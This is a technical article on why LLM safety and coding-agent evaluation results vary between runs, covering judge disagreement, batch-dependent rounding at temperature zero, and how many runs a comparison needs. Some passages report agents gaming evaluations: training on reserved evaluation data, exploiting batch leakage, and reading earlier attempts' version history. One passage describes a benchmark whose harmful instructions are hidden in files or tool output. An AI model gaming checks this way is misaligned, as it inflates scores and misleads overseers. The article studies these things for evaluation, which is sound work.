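Because these numbers differ so much, an evaluator can save effort by running every prompt a few times and then repeating only those with mixed labels. Yagubyan recommends this approach for judges, with 5 to 10 calls for each comparison at first and 20 to 50 for the ambiguous ones. In that study, 28% of the questions needed at least 15 calls before the majority was 90% reliable.

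Determining the usual label is hardly worth the effort in the closest cases, because the difference between 45% and 55% compliance changes the label but matters little for safety. A majority label also discards useful information. The copyright request with 7 full answers out of 20 counts as "partial", and it would count as "refuse" if the other 13 answers had been refusals, but a user who asked a few times would probably get the text. Reporting the share of each label keeps this information, but the shares are imprecise. Even if all 20 answers came from one temperature, 7 full answers would give a compliance rate of 35%, give or take about 20 points.

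### When the judge changes its mind

A flip can come from the model or from the judge. Larsen had both judges label the answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and they agreed on 89.1% of 35,005 answers. Most answers were refusals, however, so two judges who assigned labels at random in their usual proportions would already agree on 71.2%. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (0.891 − 0.712)/(1 − 0.712) ≈ 0.62

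A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), a single judge received three equivalent wordings of its instructions, and the mean kappa between its labels under different wordings was 0.75. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026), three people sorted 50 answers into refusals and non-refusals, and the kappa between pairs of people ranged from 0.63 to 0.79. These comparisons are rough, because kappa depends on the number of labels and on how common each one is.

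Larsen's Haiku judge labelled 940 answers as compliance that the Llama judge had labelled as refusals, and the reverse happened only 6 times. On the same answers, the refusal rate was 87.0% with the Llama judge and 80.4% with Haiku, a gap that more seeds would not close.

A judge that is merely strict labels the same text the same way every time. To test whether Haiku did, Larsen looked for prompts that had five byte-identical answers at temperature zero, so that any difference in labels had to come from the judge. Haiku gave mixed labels to the identical answers for only one of Llama's 643 such prompts, and for 9 of Qwen 2.5's 154 (5.8%).

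The judge alone caused at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature zero, and possibly many more. If Haiku was equally inconsistent on the other 722 prompts, it would have produced about 51 of the 81 flips even if Qwen had never changed its decision. This estimate is uncertain because it extrapolates from nine cases, and prompts with identical answers may be unusual in other ways. Still, Qwen's flip rate at temperature zero partly reflects the judge's inconsistency.

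Larsen also recalculated the flip rate using only the answers on which both judges agreed. Averaged over Llama and Qwen 2.5, it fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen points out that this drop does not measure the share of flips caused by the judge. Removing disputed answers also removes real changes in the model's behaviour, since an inconsistent model tends to write borderline text, and the remaining answers may contain errors that both judges share.

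Many flips involved the middle label, "partial". When Larsen merged it with "comply", the average flip rate of the four models fell from 24.9% to 17.8%. Merging it with "refuse" instead lowered the rate to 11.4%. This last figure is the most relevant to someone worried about full compliance, because it means that about one prompt in nine received a complete answer in some configurations but not in others.

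Haiku ran at a temperature of 1.0, the default in Anthropic's interface, and this setting probably made it less consistent. Lowering the temperature helps some judges more than others. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) tested four judges on general benchmarks at temperature zero, each fixed to one version. One judge changed its verdict on 0.13% of items and another on 5% to 10%.

An evaluator can separate the two sources of variation by collecting several answers per prompt and several judge calls per answer. The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), which does not test safety, used three of each. Its answers varied 1.6 to 3.1 times as much as the judge did, so its budget was better spent on new answers than on more judge calls. An evaluator with Qwen's answers and Haiku as the judge might reach the opposite conclusion.

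### Newer and larger models

Larsen warns that larger models may behave differently. Howard and colleagues provide the closest test, with seven open models of up to 27 billion parameters. They took the prompts that each model refused at temperature zero and collected ten more answers at higher temperatures. At 1.0, the share of these prompts that received at least one coherent non-refusal was:

| Model | Answered at least once in ten |
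|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 6.8% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 10.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 10.9% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 14.2% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 16.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17.2% |

The largest model was among the less consistent ones, so size alone does not remove the problem, at least up to 27 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B looks far more stable here than in Larsen's study, where it flipped on 27.3% of prompts. Howard and colleagues used two labels instead of three and took the majority of three judges. They started only from prompts that the model refused at temperature zero, some of which were harmless. Their sampling rule discarded improbable tokens, while Larsen allowed any token. Any of these choices would lower the flip rate, so the rate depends on the test design as well as the model.

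The best evidence on commercial models concerns harmless requests. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent six of these models thousands of prompts from public collections in August 2026, then reran each refused benign prompt four times on the same model. The four new answers included both refusals and non-refusals for 1.9% of these prompts with GPT-5.6 Sol, 10.1% with Claude Opus 5 and 15.0% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

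These figures depend heavily on the judges. Two judges labelled each answer, and they tended to disagree about the borderline answers that decide whether a prompt counts as mixed. Depending on how Jordan treated the disputed answers, the share for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 1.1% to 29.1%. Jordan therefore treats the shares as order-of-magnitude estimates and advises against using them to rank models. The shares are also weak evidence about harmful requests, though the same model varies on those too. In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety test for agents, its failure rate was 3% in one run and 8% within five runs.

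### Unstable labels, steady averages

A model can flip on many prompts while its average refusal rate barely moves, because some prompts change from refusal to compliance and others change back. Larsen's figures allow a rough calculation for Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1.0. A single answer differed from the majority for 9.7% of prompts. The answer variance of the refusal rate can't be larger than that share, because x(1 − x) is never larger than x or 1 − x. With 876 prompts and one answer each,

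standard error ≤ √(0.097/876) ≈ 0.011

The half-width of the 95% interval is therefore at most about 2.1 points for the average over these particular prompts. A single run can still measure that average well even if it gives a tenth of the prompts a label other than their usual one.

Estimating the average more precisely and labelling individual questions more reliably also call for different designs. Jordan's main experiment tested whether a model grants a small request more readily after refusing a larger one. For Claude Opus 5, 60 questions with one answer per condition gave a half-width of 12.9 points, while ten questions with ten answers each gave 19.4 points, despite requiring more answers. The ten answers per question would have been far more useful for labelling individual questions.

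The calculation for Llama assumes that the answers to different prompts in one run are independent. Results from Howard and colleagues suggest that they may not be. At temperature 2.0, Gemma 4 E4B preserved 86.3% of its refusals on a set of 967 prompts, with a standard deviation of 5.1 points across ten seeds. If the answers were independent, the standard deviation would be at most √(0.863 × 0.137/967), or 1.1 points. A run of 967 prompts was thus about as noisy as a run of 45 independent prompts. On the same set, the spread exceeded the corresponding limit for six of the seven models.

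A likely cause is that all the prompts in a run shared a seed. If the software restarts its random number generator for each prompt, it uses the same random numbers to sample the first token of every answer. Numbers that produce an unusual opening can then turn many refusals into non-refusals at once. Larsen also used the same five seeds for all prompts, so the half-width of 2.1 points may be too small.

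An evaluator cannot detect this dependence from the scores within a single run, because the same seed affects them all. Comparing the totals of several runs can reveal it, even though Wang showed that run totals are a poor way to estimate answer variance when answers are independent. The evaluator can avoid the dependence by giving every prompt a different seed in every run, which takes no extra computation.

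## Refusals at temperature zero: batch size and hardware

At temperature zero, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even though it always picks its most probable token. In Larsen's study, Qwen 2.5 worded all five answers identically for fewer than a fifth of the harmful requests, though the label usually stayed the same. The differences start with rounding errors, which depend on what else the computer is doing. Ten runs can therefore disagree for reasons unrelated to sampling, or agree perfectly because they ran under the same conditions.

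### From a rounding error to a different answer

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines Lab (2025) added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different sums.

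A language model computes each token from very many such sums. It usually runs on graphics processors (GPUs) in a 16-bit number format called BF16, which keeps only two to three significant digits.

The same prompt can produce slightly different numbers at different times of day because the order of the additions depends on the *batch*, the group of requests that a server processes together. A busy server forms larger batches than an idle one. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with a sum of four numbers. When the batch contains one request, the software splits the sum between two cores to keep both busy, which gives (a + b) + (c + d). When the batch contains four requests, each core has enough to do and adds whole sums from left to right, which gives ((a + b) + c) + d. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, found that batch changes matter more than the common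 explanation, which is that a GPU's many cores finish at unpredictable times. A GPU that multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times gave exactly the same result each time.

For most operations, only the size and shape of the batch matter. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-42* that the content of the other requests does not affect the calculation, and that a request's position in the batch usually doesn't either. The number and type of GPUs can also change the order of the additions.

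At temperature zero, a rounding error changes the answer only if the top two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%.

The formula that turns a model's internal scores into probabilities explains why ties are so sensitive. With two candidate tokens whose scores are z₁ and z₂, the probability of the first is

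p = 1/(1 + e^−(z₁ − z₂))

and a small change d in the difference between the scores changes p by about p(1 − p)d. If d is 0.1, a probability of 50% moves by 2.5 percentage points, but a probability of 99% moves by only 0.1. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, confirmed this pattern by running each set-up 50 times on three NVIDIA GPUs and a Huawei processor. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. The size of the shifts was similar for all the processors and models.

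One changed token can change the rest of the answer, because the model generates each token from the ones before it. Gond and colleagues sent 350 requests to Llama 3.1 8B one at a time, then again under realistic traffic. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, and almost no tokens matched in sequence after it. Thinking Machines Lab asked a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All of them shared the same first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of the 1,000 responses gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

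A refusal often shows in the first few words, before rounding errors have had many chances to change the output. Rounding errors have more chances to do so in long answers and long chains of reasoning.

### Twelve ways to run the same test

Yuan and colleagues measured how much this affects benchmark scores. They ran four models at temperature zero in 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They repeated the tests in FP32, a 32-bit format that keeps about seven decimal digits. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points, for two mathematics tests:

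| Model | 30 problems, BF16 | 30 problems, FP32 | 500 problems, BF16 | 500 problems, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The two DeepSeek models reason at length before answering, and their scores varied most. In BF16, more than 90% of the first model's answers to the 500 problems changed somewhere in the text between configurations, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Its accuracy on those problems varied by only about one percentage point, because many of the changes did not affect the final result and others cancelled out. On the 30-problem test, a single changed result moves the score by 3.3 percentage points.

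Yuan and colleagues found more variation in token probabilities with small batches, while Fu and colleagues found more with large ones. But Fu and colleagues used a single GPU, and Yuan and colleagues used two or four. Given these conflicting results, an evaluator should not assume that small batches are stable.

Yuan and colleagues also ran the models at a temperature of 0.7 and concluded that evaluators may need substantially more runs in BF16 than in FP32. Their data support this only weakly. For the first DeepSeek model on the 30 problems, the average of 16 runs had a standard deviation across six configurations of 1.7 points in BF16 and 1.2 in FP32. With 64 runs, it was 0.4 in BF16 and 0.7 in FP32. If the answer variance was about 0.1 per problem, random sampling alone would produce a standard deviation of 1.4 points with 16 runs and 0.7 with 64. Above temperature zero, rounding errors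 may therefore act mostly like a change of seed, changing which answers the model gives without adding much to the variance from sampling.

### Batching and refusals

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined whether rounding errors change refusals as well as mathematics scores, in four linked studies at temperature zero. Each study compared a model's answers to the same prompts under different batch conditions.

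In the initial study, Kadadekar varied the batch size from 1 to 32 on three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and scored 31,410 answers. The safety prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks and tests for social bias, while the capability prompts, used for comparison, covered knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. Safety labels flipped in 0.51% of cases and capability labels in 0.14%, which suggested that batching affects refusals in particular.

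However, automated rules had assigned the labels, and when Kadadekar checked 63 candidate flips by hand, only 17 were genuine changes in behaviour. Many of the others were reworded refusals that the rules had misread. The corrected flip rate, which rests on one reviewer's judgement, is about 0.16%, or less than one prompt in 500. That is close to the uncorrected rate for capability labels. Refusals are harder to score automatically than multiple-choice answers, so scoring errors may explain much of the original difference between the two rates.

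Larsen's much higher flip rate at temperature zero, 7.8%, also includes the judge's inconsistency and counts any disagreement among five answers.

Kadadekar then extended the comparison to 15 models and 127,224 records. Safety labels flipped 0.94 times as often as capability labels, so batching did not generally affect safety more. Among flips between refusal and compliance, 159 went towards refusal and 81 towards compliance. The flip rate ranged from zero to 2.39% across models. Automated rules again assigned the labels, and if they produced the same share of false flips as in the initial study, the highest true rate would be about 0.6%.

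The type of alignment training did not predict which models flipped most, although 15 models are too few to rule out a connection. How often a model's text changed at all when the batch size changed was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.91 (95% interval 0.65 to 0.97). Some correlation is inevitable, because a label can only flip genuinely if the text changes. The measure is still useful for screening, since comparing texts requires no judge.

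Another study tested whether the other requests in a batch affect safety. It used 14,250 records, a fixed batch size of eight and five mixtures of neighbouring requests, and found no overall effect. But it could reliably detect only changes of at least 4.7 percentage points, which is about 30 times the corrected flip rate from the initial study and twice the highest uncorrected rate among the 15 models. It would therefore have missed an effect as small as those in the other studies.

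The limit may be weaker than 4.7 points, because Kadadekar could confirm for only 22.1% of requests that they had shared a batch as intended. If none of the others did, sharing a batch would have had to change the labels of the confirmed requests by about 21 points (4.7/0.221) to produce a detectable overall change. Of the 31 flips that occurred, 28 went in the unsafe direction. Kadadekar gives a 95% interval of 75% to 97% for that share, but the flips come from three conditions. If the same prompts flipped in more than one condition, the 31 flips are not independent and the interval is too narrow.

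In the last study, Kadadekar tested the cause directly by rerunning 55 cases that had appeared to flip in the initial study. The reruns used an NVIDIA H100 GPU and vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. In the normal mode, 22 labels flipped. No labels flipped and no text changed in vLLM's *batch-invariant* mode, which adds numbers in the same order for every batch size.

This is strong evidence that batch-dependent rounding caused the 22 flips. Kadadekar selected the 55 cases because they had flipped before, so the result does not give a flip rate for ordinary prompts. Yet 33 of them did not flip again in the normal mode, so a list of fragile prompts from one server may not reliably predict which prompts are fragile on another. All four studies used small or medium-sized models, and long reasoning could make refusals less stable.

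### Ten runs in the same batch

An evaluator who repeats a test at temperature zero may see no variation, because a script that sends the same prompts in the same order to an otherwise idle server can produce identical batches in every run. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a server given exactly the same requests will return the same output. Ten runs then produce ten copies of one result, and an interval computed from their spread has zero width. Users send their requests to a server whose batches change constantly, so they may see variation that the repeated runs did not capture.

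Suppose a model always complies with 35 of 500 harmful requests, always refuses 455, and is nearly tied between complying and refusing on the other ten, complying with each in half of all batch conditions. Its average harm rate across batch conditions is 8%. Under one batch condition it might comply with seven of the ten, which gives 8.4%, and every repeat under that condition will give 8.4% again.

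Now suppose the evaluator uses ten server sessions with different batch conditions. If the ten fragile prompts flip independently of each other, the rate has a standard deviation of 0.32 points between sessions, and the 95% half-width is about 0.2 points. At the extreme, if all ten flip together, the half-width is about 0.7 points. The evaluator can tell these cases apart only by comparing sessions, since a single session gives only one outcome for each prompt.

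Both half-widths are small compared with the 2.4 points of uncertainty about similar prompts in general. Batch conditions hardly matter for a harm rate over a wide population of requests if flips are as rare as Kadadekar found. They matter more for the average on a fixed set of prompts or the label of one particular prompt.

Sending a prompt many times at once does not solve the problem, because the copies are likely to land in the same batch and, since position in the batch usually makes no difference, will tend to return the same text. Even deliberately changing the batch size may yield few distinct answers. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports tests of SGLang, another program for serving language models. Fifty trials of one prompt at various batch sizes produced only three or four different texts. Another test, which mixed prompts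 of different lengths, produced up to 18 different texts.

The server session is therefore a level of the experiment, much like the execution of a Java program, and the evaluator should repeat the test across sessions. At temperature zero, a second run under identical batch conditions adds no information, so one run per session is enough. The evaluator should compute the interval from the session averages.

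Sessions should vary in the same ways as real use. The evaluator can shuffle the prompts, vary the number of simultaneous requests, and add background traffic. If the provider uses several types of GPU, the sessions should include them too. Kadadekar's low confirmation rate is a reason to record the actual batch sizes instead of assuming that requests sent together were processed together. With a commercial model, the evaluator usually cannot see or control the batches, so the best substitute is to spread the runs over different hours and days.

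### Removing the variation or sampling it

The alternative is to make the computation deterministic. With batch-invariant software, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's answers about Feynman were identical. This software is slower because it cannot use the fastest order of additions for each batch. In a separate test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short answers took 55 seconds instead of 26. Improving one component reduced the time to 42 seconds. LMSYS later reduced the average slowdown to about 34%.

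Larger models can lose more speed. Zhao and colleagues found that vLLM's batch-invariant mode produced up to 74% fewer tokens per second, so a run could take almost four times as long. The mode can also slow down other users' requests on the same server. In a test by Gond and colleagues, one request that needed a deterministic answer forced a batch of 11 into the slower mode, which cut the speed of all 11 by more than half.

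Newer methods avoid some of this slowdown. Zhao and colleagues first process each prompt separately, then pad every batch to the same size with dummy entries so that the additions always happen in the same order. One token-generation step took 32.6 milliseconds with their method, 88.4 in the batch-invariant mode and 19.4 in the normal mode. Gond and colleagues generate tokens at normal speed, check them in fixed-size groups, and redo any that differ. *MarginGate* (2026) checks only tokens where the leading candidates are close.

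None of this guarantees the same answer on another type of GPU. Zhao and colleagues explicitly exclude changes in hardware, software version and the number of GPUs that share a model. Computing in FP32 helps with hardware differences, but Yuan and colleagues report that it doubles memory use and running time. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the model in 16 bits and computes in 32. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers differed between configurations.

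Sampling the variation needs no special software, but five sessions take about five times as much compute as one. In the tests above, a deterministic run took between about 1.3 and 4 times as much compute as a normal one, so determinism usually takes less compute if the goal is only to reproduce a result exactly. It is also useful for finding software faults and detecting unintended changes to a model. It is less decisive for comparing two versions of a model, because any update changes the sums slightly and can flip a nearly tied prompt by accident.

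A deterministic result can also be misleading. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that a language model is a probability distribution over answers, and that testing one answer per prompt misses the dangerous ones. A harmful answer with a probability of 1% may never appear at temperature zero, but it has a 15% chance of appearing at least once in 16 samples. The paper also includes a table in which such testing misses more of the risk in stronger models, but its figures are described as simulated. The argument from probability doesn't depend on the table, but it doesn't establish how large the hidden risk is in real models.

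The objection is to testing only at temperature zero, not to deterministic arithmetic. SGLang lets the user give each request its own seed, so an evaluator can draw 16 different answers at a normal temperature and later reproduce all of them exactly. Joshi and colleagues accept deterministic modes for debugging and regression tests. They want evaluators to keep the distribution of answers and their meaning stable, not the exact wording.

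Leaving the rounding errors in place would not reveal the hidden answers either. At temperature zero, they change the output only when the top tokens are nearly tied, so a token with a 1% probability will practically never appear. Even for nearly tied tokens, they do not reproduce the probabilities. If "Queens" and "New York City" were almost equally likely in the answers about Feynman, sampling at temperature 1 would have produced them about equally often, instead of the 992 times and 8 times seen at temperature zero.

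Varying the batch conditions is the right approach when the product itself runs at temperature zero on ordinary servers. Some providers may make this unnecessary. According to *DeepSeek V4 Infra* (2026), an engineer's blog post, the Chinese developer DeepSeek built batch-invariant software for its V4 model. If a provider serves a model this way, the evaluator should test it in the same mode, where varying the batch size adds no information.

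## Coding agents run ten times on the same tasks

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, such as reading files, running commands and editing code. A program called a *scaffold* gives the model its tools and returns the result of each step. One attempt can take minutes, and a small difference at the start can affect every later step.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems reported in open-source Python projects. The agent edits the project's code, and automated tests decide whether it has solved the problem, so no judge model adds noise. The researchers tested each of three models with each of two scaffolds, both at temperature zero and at the model's recommended temperature. These twelve configurations produced 60,000 attempts in total.

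The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved. The number after the ± is the standard deviation between runs, in percentage points.

| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
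| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The gap between the best and worst of ten runs was 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. This gap tends to widen as runs are added, so the standard deviation is more useful for planning. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, two runs of the same agent will differ by two points or more about 35% of the time. A reported two-point gain based on one run of each agent may therefore be due to chance.

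No configuration's scores varied less at temperature zero, and four configurations' scores varied more. But a standard deviation from ten runs is a rough estimate. If ten runs give a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the 95% interval for the true value goes from 1.0 to 2.7. The twelve standard deviations in the table differ about as much as they would by chance if every configuration had the same true value, around 1.4 points. The data therefore show that scores still vary at temperature zero, but don't establish that they vary more.

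Two fixed settings, the temperature and the scaffold, affected scores far more than chance did. Setting the temperature to zero lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points with one scaffold and 15 with the other. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks with one scaffold and 34.9% with the other.

### How two attempts diverge

One task asks for a change to Django, a web framework, to make it easier to loop over the pages of a long list. In two attempts at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens. At the 94th, one attempt continued with a plan to search for the relevant code and the other with a plan to check Django's source. In the first attempt, the model then searched a single file, inserted the new code in the wrong place and broke the file's syntax. In the second, it searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task. The model had not used a tool in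 either attempt before the wording changed, so the difference must have come from the model's computation, presumably from rounding errors.

Attempts usually diverged within the first 1% of their length. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the median first difference was at token 5 at the recommended temperature and token 56 at temperature zero. For Qwen3-32B with the same scaffold, the medians were token 9 and token 32.

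Bjarnason and colleagues expect scores to vary more on longer tasks because early differences have more steps to grow, but their token analysis does not test this. Most early differences are harmless changes of wording, and delaying the first one does not necessarily make scores steadier. DeepSWE-preview's runs diverged about ten times later at temperature zero than at the higher temperature, but the standard deviation of its score between runs was 1.0 points at both.

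### Nine runs for two points, 36 for one

To compare two agents, suppose each completes n runs and the standard deviation between runs is σ for both. Each average then has variance σ²/n, and the difference between the averages has variance 2σ²/n. With a 5% risk of a false alarm, the observed difference counts as significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To pass that threshold 80% of the time, the true difference δ has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above it:

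δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2σ²/n)

Solving for n gives

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ² ≈ 15.7 × σ²/δ²

With σ = 1.5 points, a difference of two points requires 8.8 runs, or 9 in whole runs, and a difference of one point requires 36. Bjarnason and colleagues also give counts for the smallest and largest standard deviations they observed:

| True difference | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
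|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These are runs per agent, so comparing two agents takes twice as many. Planning with the 0.7 column is risky because 0.7 is the lowest of twelve rough estimates and is probably too low.

The two models that Bjarnason and colleagues ran on their own hardware used about 3,500 GPU hours for 80 runs. At that rate, detecting a one-point difference between two such agents would take about 3,150 GPU hours.

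The entries of one and two runs assume that the researcher already knows σ. A single run per agent gives no information about the variation between runs. With two runs per agent, the researcher can estimate σ, but so poorly that the threshold for significance rises from 1.96 standard errors to 4.30. If σ is 1.5, a true difference of five points would then reach significance only about 45% of the time. For the larger counts, estimating σ from the same data adds only about one run per agent.

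Individual task results give a better estimate of σ than run totals do. Suppose 110 of the 500 tasks are solved in only one of two runs. Half of that share is 0.11, which estimates the answer variance, and √(0.11/500) gives a standard deviation between runs of about 1.5 points. This estimate is accurate to within about 8%, much better than an estimate from ten run totals.

The shortcut works only if the tasks within a run are independent. A slow server that affects the whole run would make the totals vary more than an estimate from the flips would predict. If answers are independent, the standard deviation of the score between runs can be at most √(p(1 − p)/500), where p is the average score. This limit is between 1.7 and 2.2 points for these agents, and none of the twelve configurations exceeds it. That rules out strong dependence of the kind that shared seeds seem to have caused in some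 refusal tests, but this check could miss weaker dependence.

The counts in the table apply only to these 500 tasks, because the variation between runs does not include prompt variance, which here means differences in difficulty between tasks. For DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym, ten runs give a score of 34.4% with a half-width of 1.1 points on this set. If the score is used as an estimate for similar tasks, the half-width is about 3.1 points, and unlimited runs would only reduce it to 2.9.

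### Fifty-two runs of one task

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of an agent's success rate on any single task. If an agent solves a task in five of ten attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from 19% to 81%. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) instead repeats one task many times. The agent receives a working program that predicts which US flights will leave late, and tries to improve it. The score is the probability that the improved program ranks a late flight above a punctual one, measured on a million flights that the agent never sees. The starting program scores 0.715.

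Each of three scaffolds ran with each of two models, and each of the six pairings completed 52 runs. The pairings' averages differed by at most 0.0095, less than the typical standard deviation of 0.0107 between runs of a single pairing. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka also compared two pairings that used the same model, averaging three runs from each. The weaker pairing came out ahead in 28% to 44% of all possible draws.

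Their formula for the number of runs is the one above with 15.7 rounded to 16. It gives 66 runs per pairing to separate the best scaffold from the worst on one model, 113 on the other, and 39 in a follow-up with a larger model. Even these numbers may be too low, because they are based on the widest gaps in the data, which tend to overstate the true gaps. With 52 runs, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.006 or more.

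The extra repetitions also exposed rare violations of the rules about data, which occurred in ten of the 312 runs. In five, the agent trained the program on labelled flights reserved for evaluation, and in the other five, it let a prediction depend on the other flights in the same batch. These ten runs included the seven highest scores in the study. Removing them lowered the best score from 0.829 to 0.770 and the typical standard deviation from 0.0133 to 0.0107. Leaving them in would have raised the number of runs needed for a comparison by about half.

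At the average rate of 3.2%, ten runs of one pairing have a 72% chance of containing no such violation. Safety evaluators are often looking for this kind of event, but an agent's average score either doesn't show it or even rises because of it.

No number of runs on one task can show how agents compare on other tasks. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka scored the same programs on flights from the following year, the programs kept only a third of their improvement over the starting program.

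### Attempts that share an environment

Repeated runs of an agent can lose independence in a way that single answers cannot, because agents change the computer they work on. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that leftover files, cached data and exhausted resources can make several attempts fail together. Leftover data can also help later runs, as in some internal tests where Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history from earlier attempts.

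A safety test can go wrong in the same way. If an agent deletes protected files in its first attempt and nobody restores them, later attempts have nothing left to delete, and the measured harm rate will be too low. The usual remedy is to start every attempt from a clean copy. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 23 business applications and restores the applications to the same initial state for each attempt.

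Agents that work together in a run share a history and affect each other's results, so resetting between runs does not make them independent of each other. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) therefore treats the run as the unit of analysis.

Clean copies also do not prevent variation that comes from outside them. Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, gives agents internet access, and Terminal-Bench (2026) identified nine tasks whose external dependencies had changed since the benchmark was built. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that success rates seem to fluctuate with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when many people use it. Anthropic's engineers have not measured this effect, but they recommend running public benchmarks at several times and on several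 days.

The timing of the runs matters because runs on the same day share that day's conditions. Suppose those conditions shift an agent's score with a standard deviation of 1 point, and runs within a day vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The mean of ten runs on a single day then has a standard error of √(1² + 1.5²/10), or about 1.1 points, but estimating it from the spread of those runs gives only about 0.5. With ten runs on ten different days, the standard error is √((1² + 1.5²)/10), or about 0.6 points, and the spread of the runs gives the correct estimate.

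Some conditions are the same for every attempt in an evaluation. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six computing-resource settings, and the success rate was 6 points higher with no limit than with the recommended limit strictly enforced. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts each, five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points. A fixed resource limit biases the average, as a fixed link order does in a timing experiment.

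### A safety test with four attempts per task

*V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 212 coding tasks that can lead them to cause harm. In some tasks the user asks for something dangerous, such as making private files available without a login. In others the dangerous instruction is hidden in a file or a tool's output. A program then checks whether the harm occurred, for example by searching a server's records for planted fake passwords.

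An agent that cannot do the work would look safe, so each task has a harmless version. A task counts only if the agent completes the harmless version in all four attempts. Every attempt starts in a fresh container, an isolated copy of the software environment. Feng and colleagues scheduled the repetitions in rounds, so the agent attempted every task once before repeating any.

Claude Opus 4.8 ran with four scaffolds, which left 769 eligible combinations of task and scaffold. Of the 3,076 attempts, 19.1% caused harm. In 574 combinations none of the four attempts was harmful, in 103 all four were, and in the other 92 the results were mixed. These published counts are enough to compute the uncertainty in several ways:

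| Calculation | Standard error | 95% half-width |
|---|---|---|
| From the averages of the four runs | 0.32 points | 1.0 points |
| From the variation among attempts in each combination | 0.33 points | 0.6 points |
| From all 3,076 attempts, pooled | 0.71 points | 1.4 points |
| From one average per combination | 1.30 points | 2.6 points |
| From one average per task | up to 2.6 points | up to 5.1 points |

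The first two rows are about the harm rate on these tasks with these scaffolds. Their half-widths differ because a standard deviation estimated from four runs requires a factor of 3.18 instead of 1.96.

The close agreement between their standard errors suggests that the rounds were independent. If the attempts within a round are independent, the mixed results predict a standard deviation of 0.65 points between runs, and the observed value was 0.64. Across the study's eleven models, the observed variance between runs averaged 1.15 times the predicted variance, which is within the range of chance. A change in the model provider's service between rounds would have raised this ratio, but a condition that stayed the same throughout all four rounds would not have affected it.

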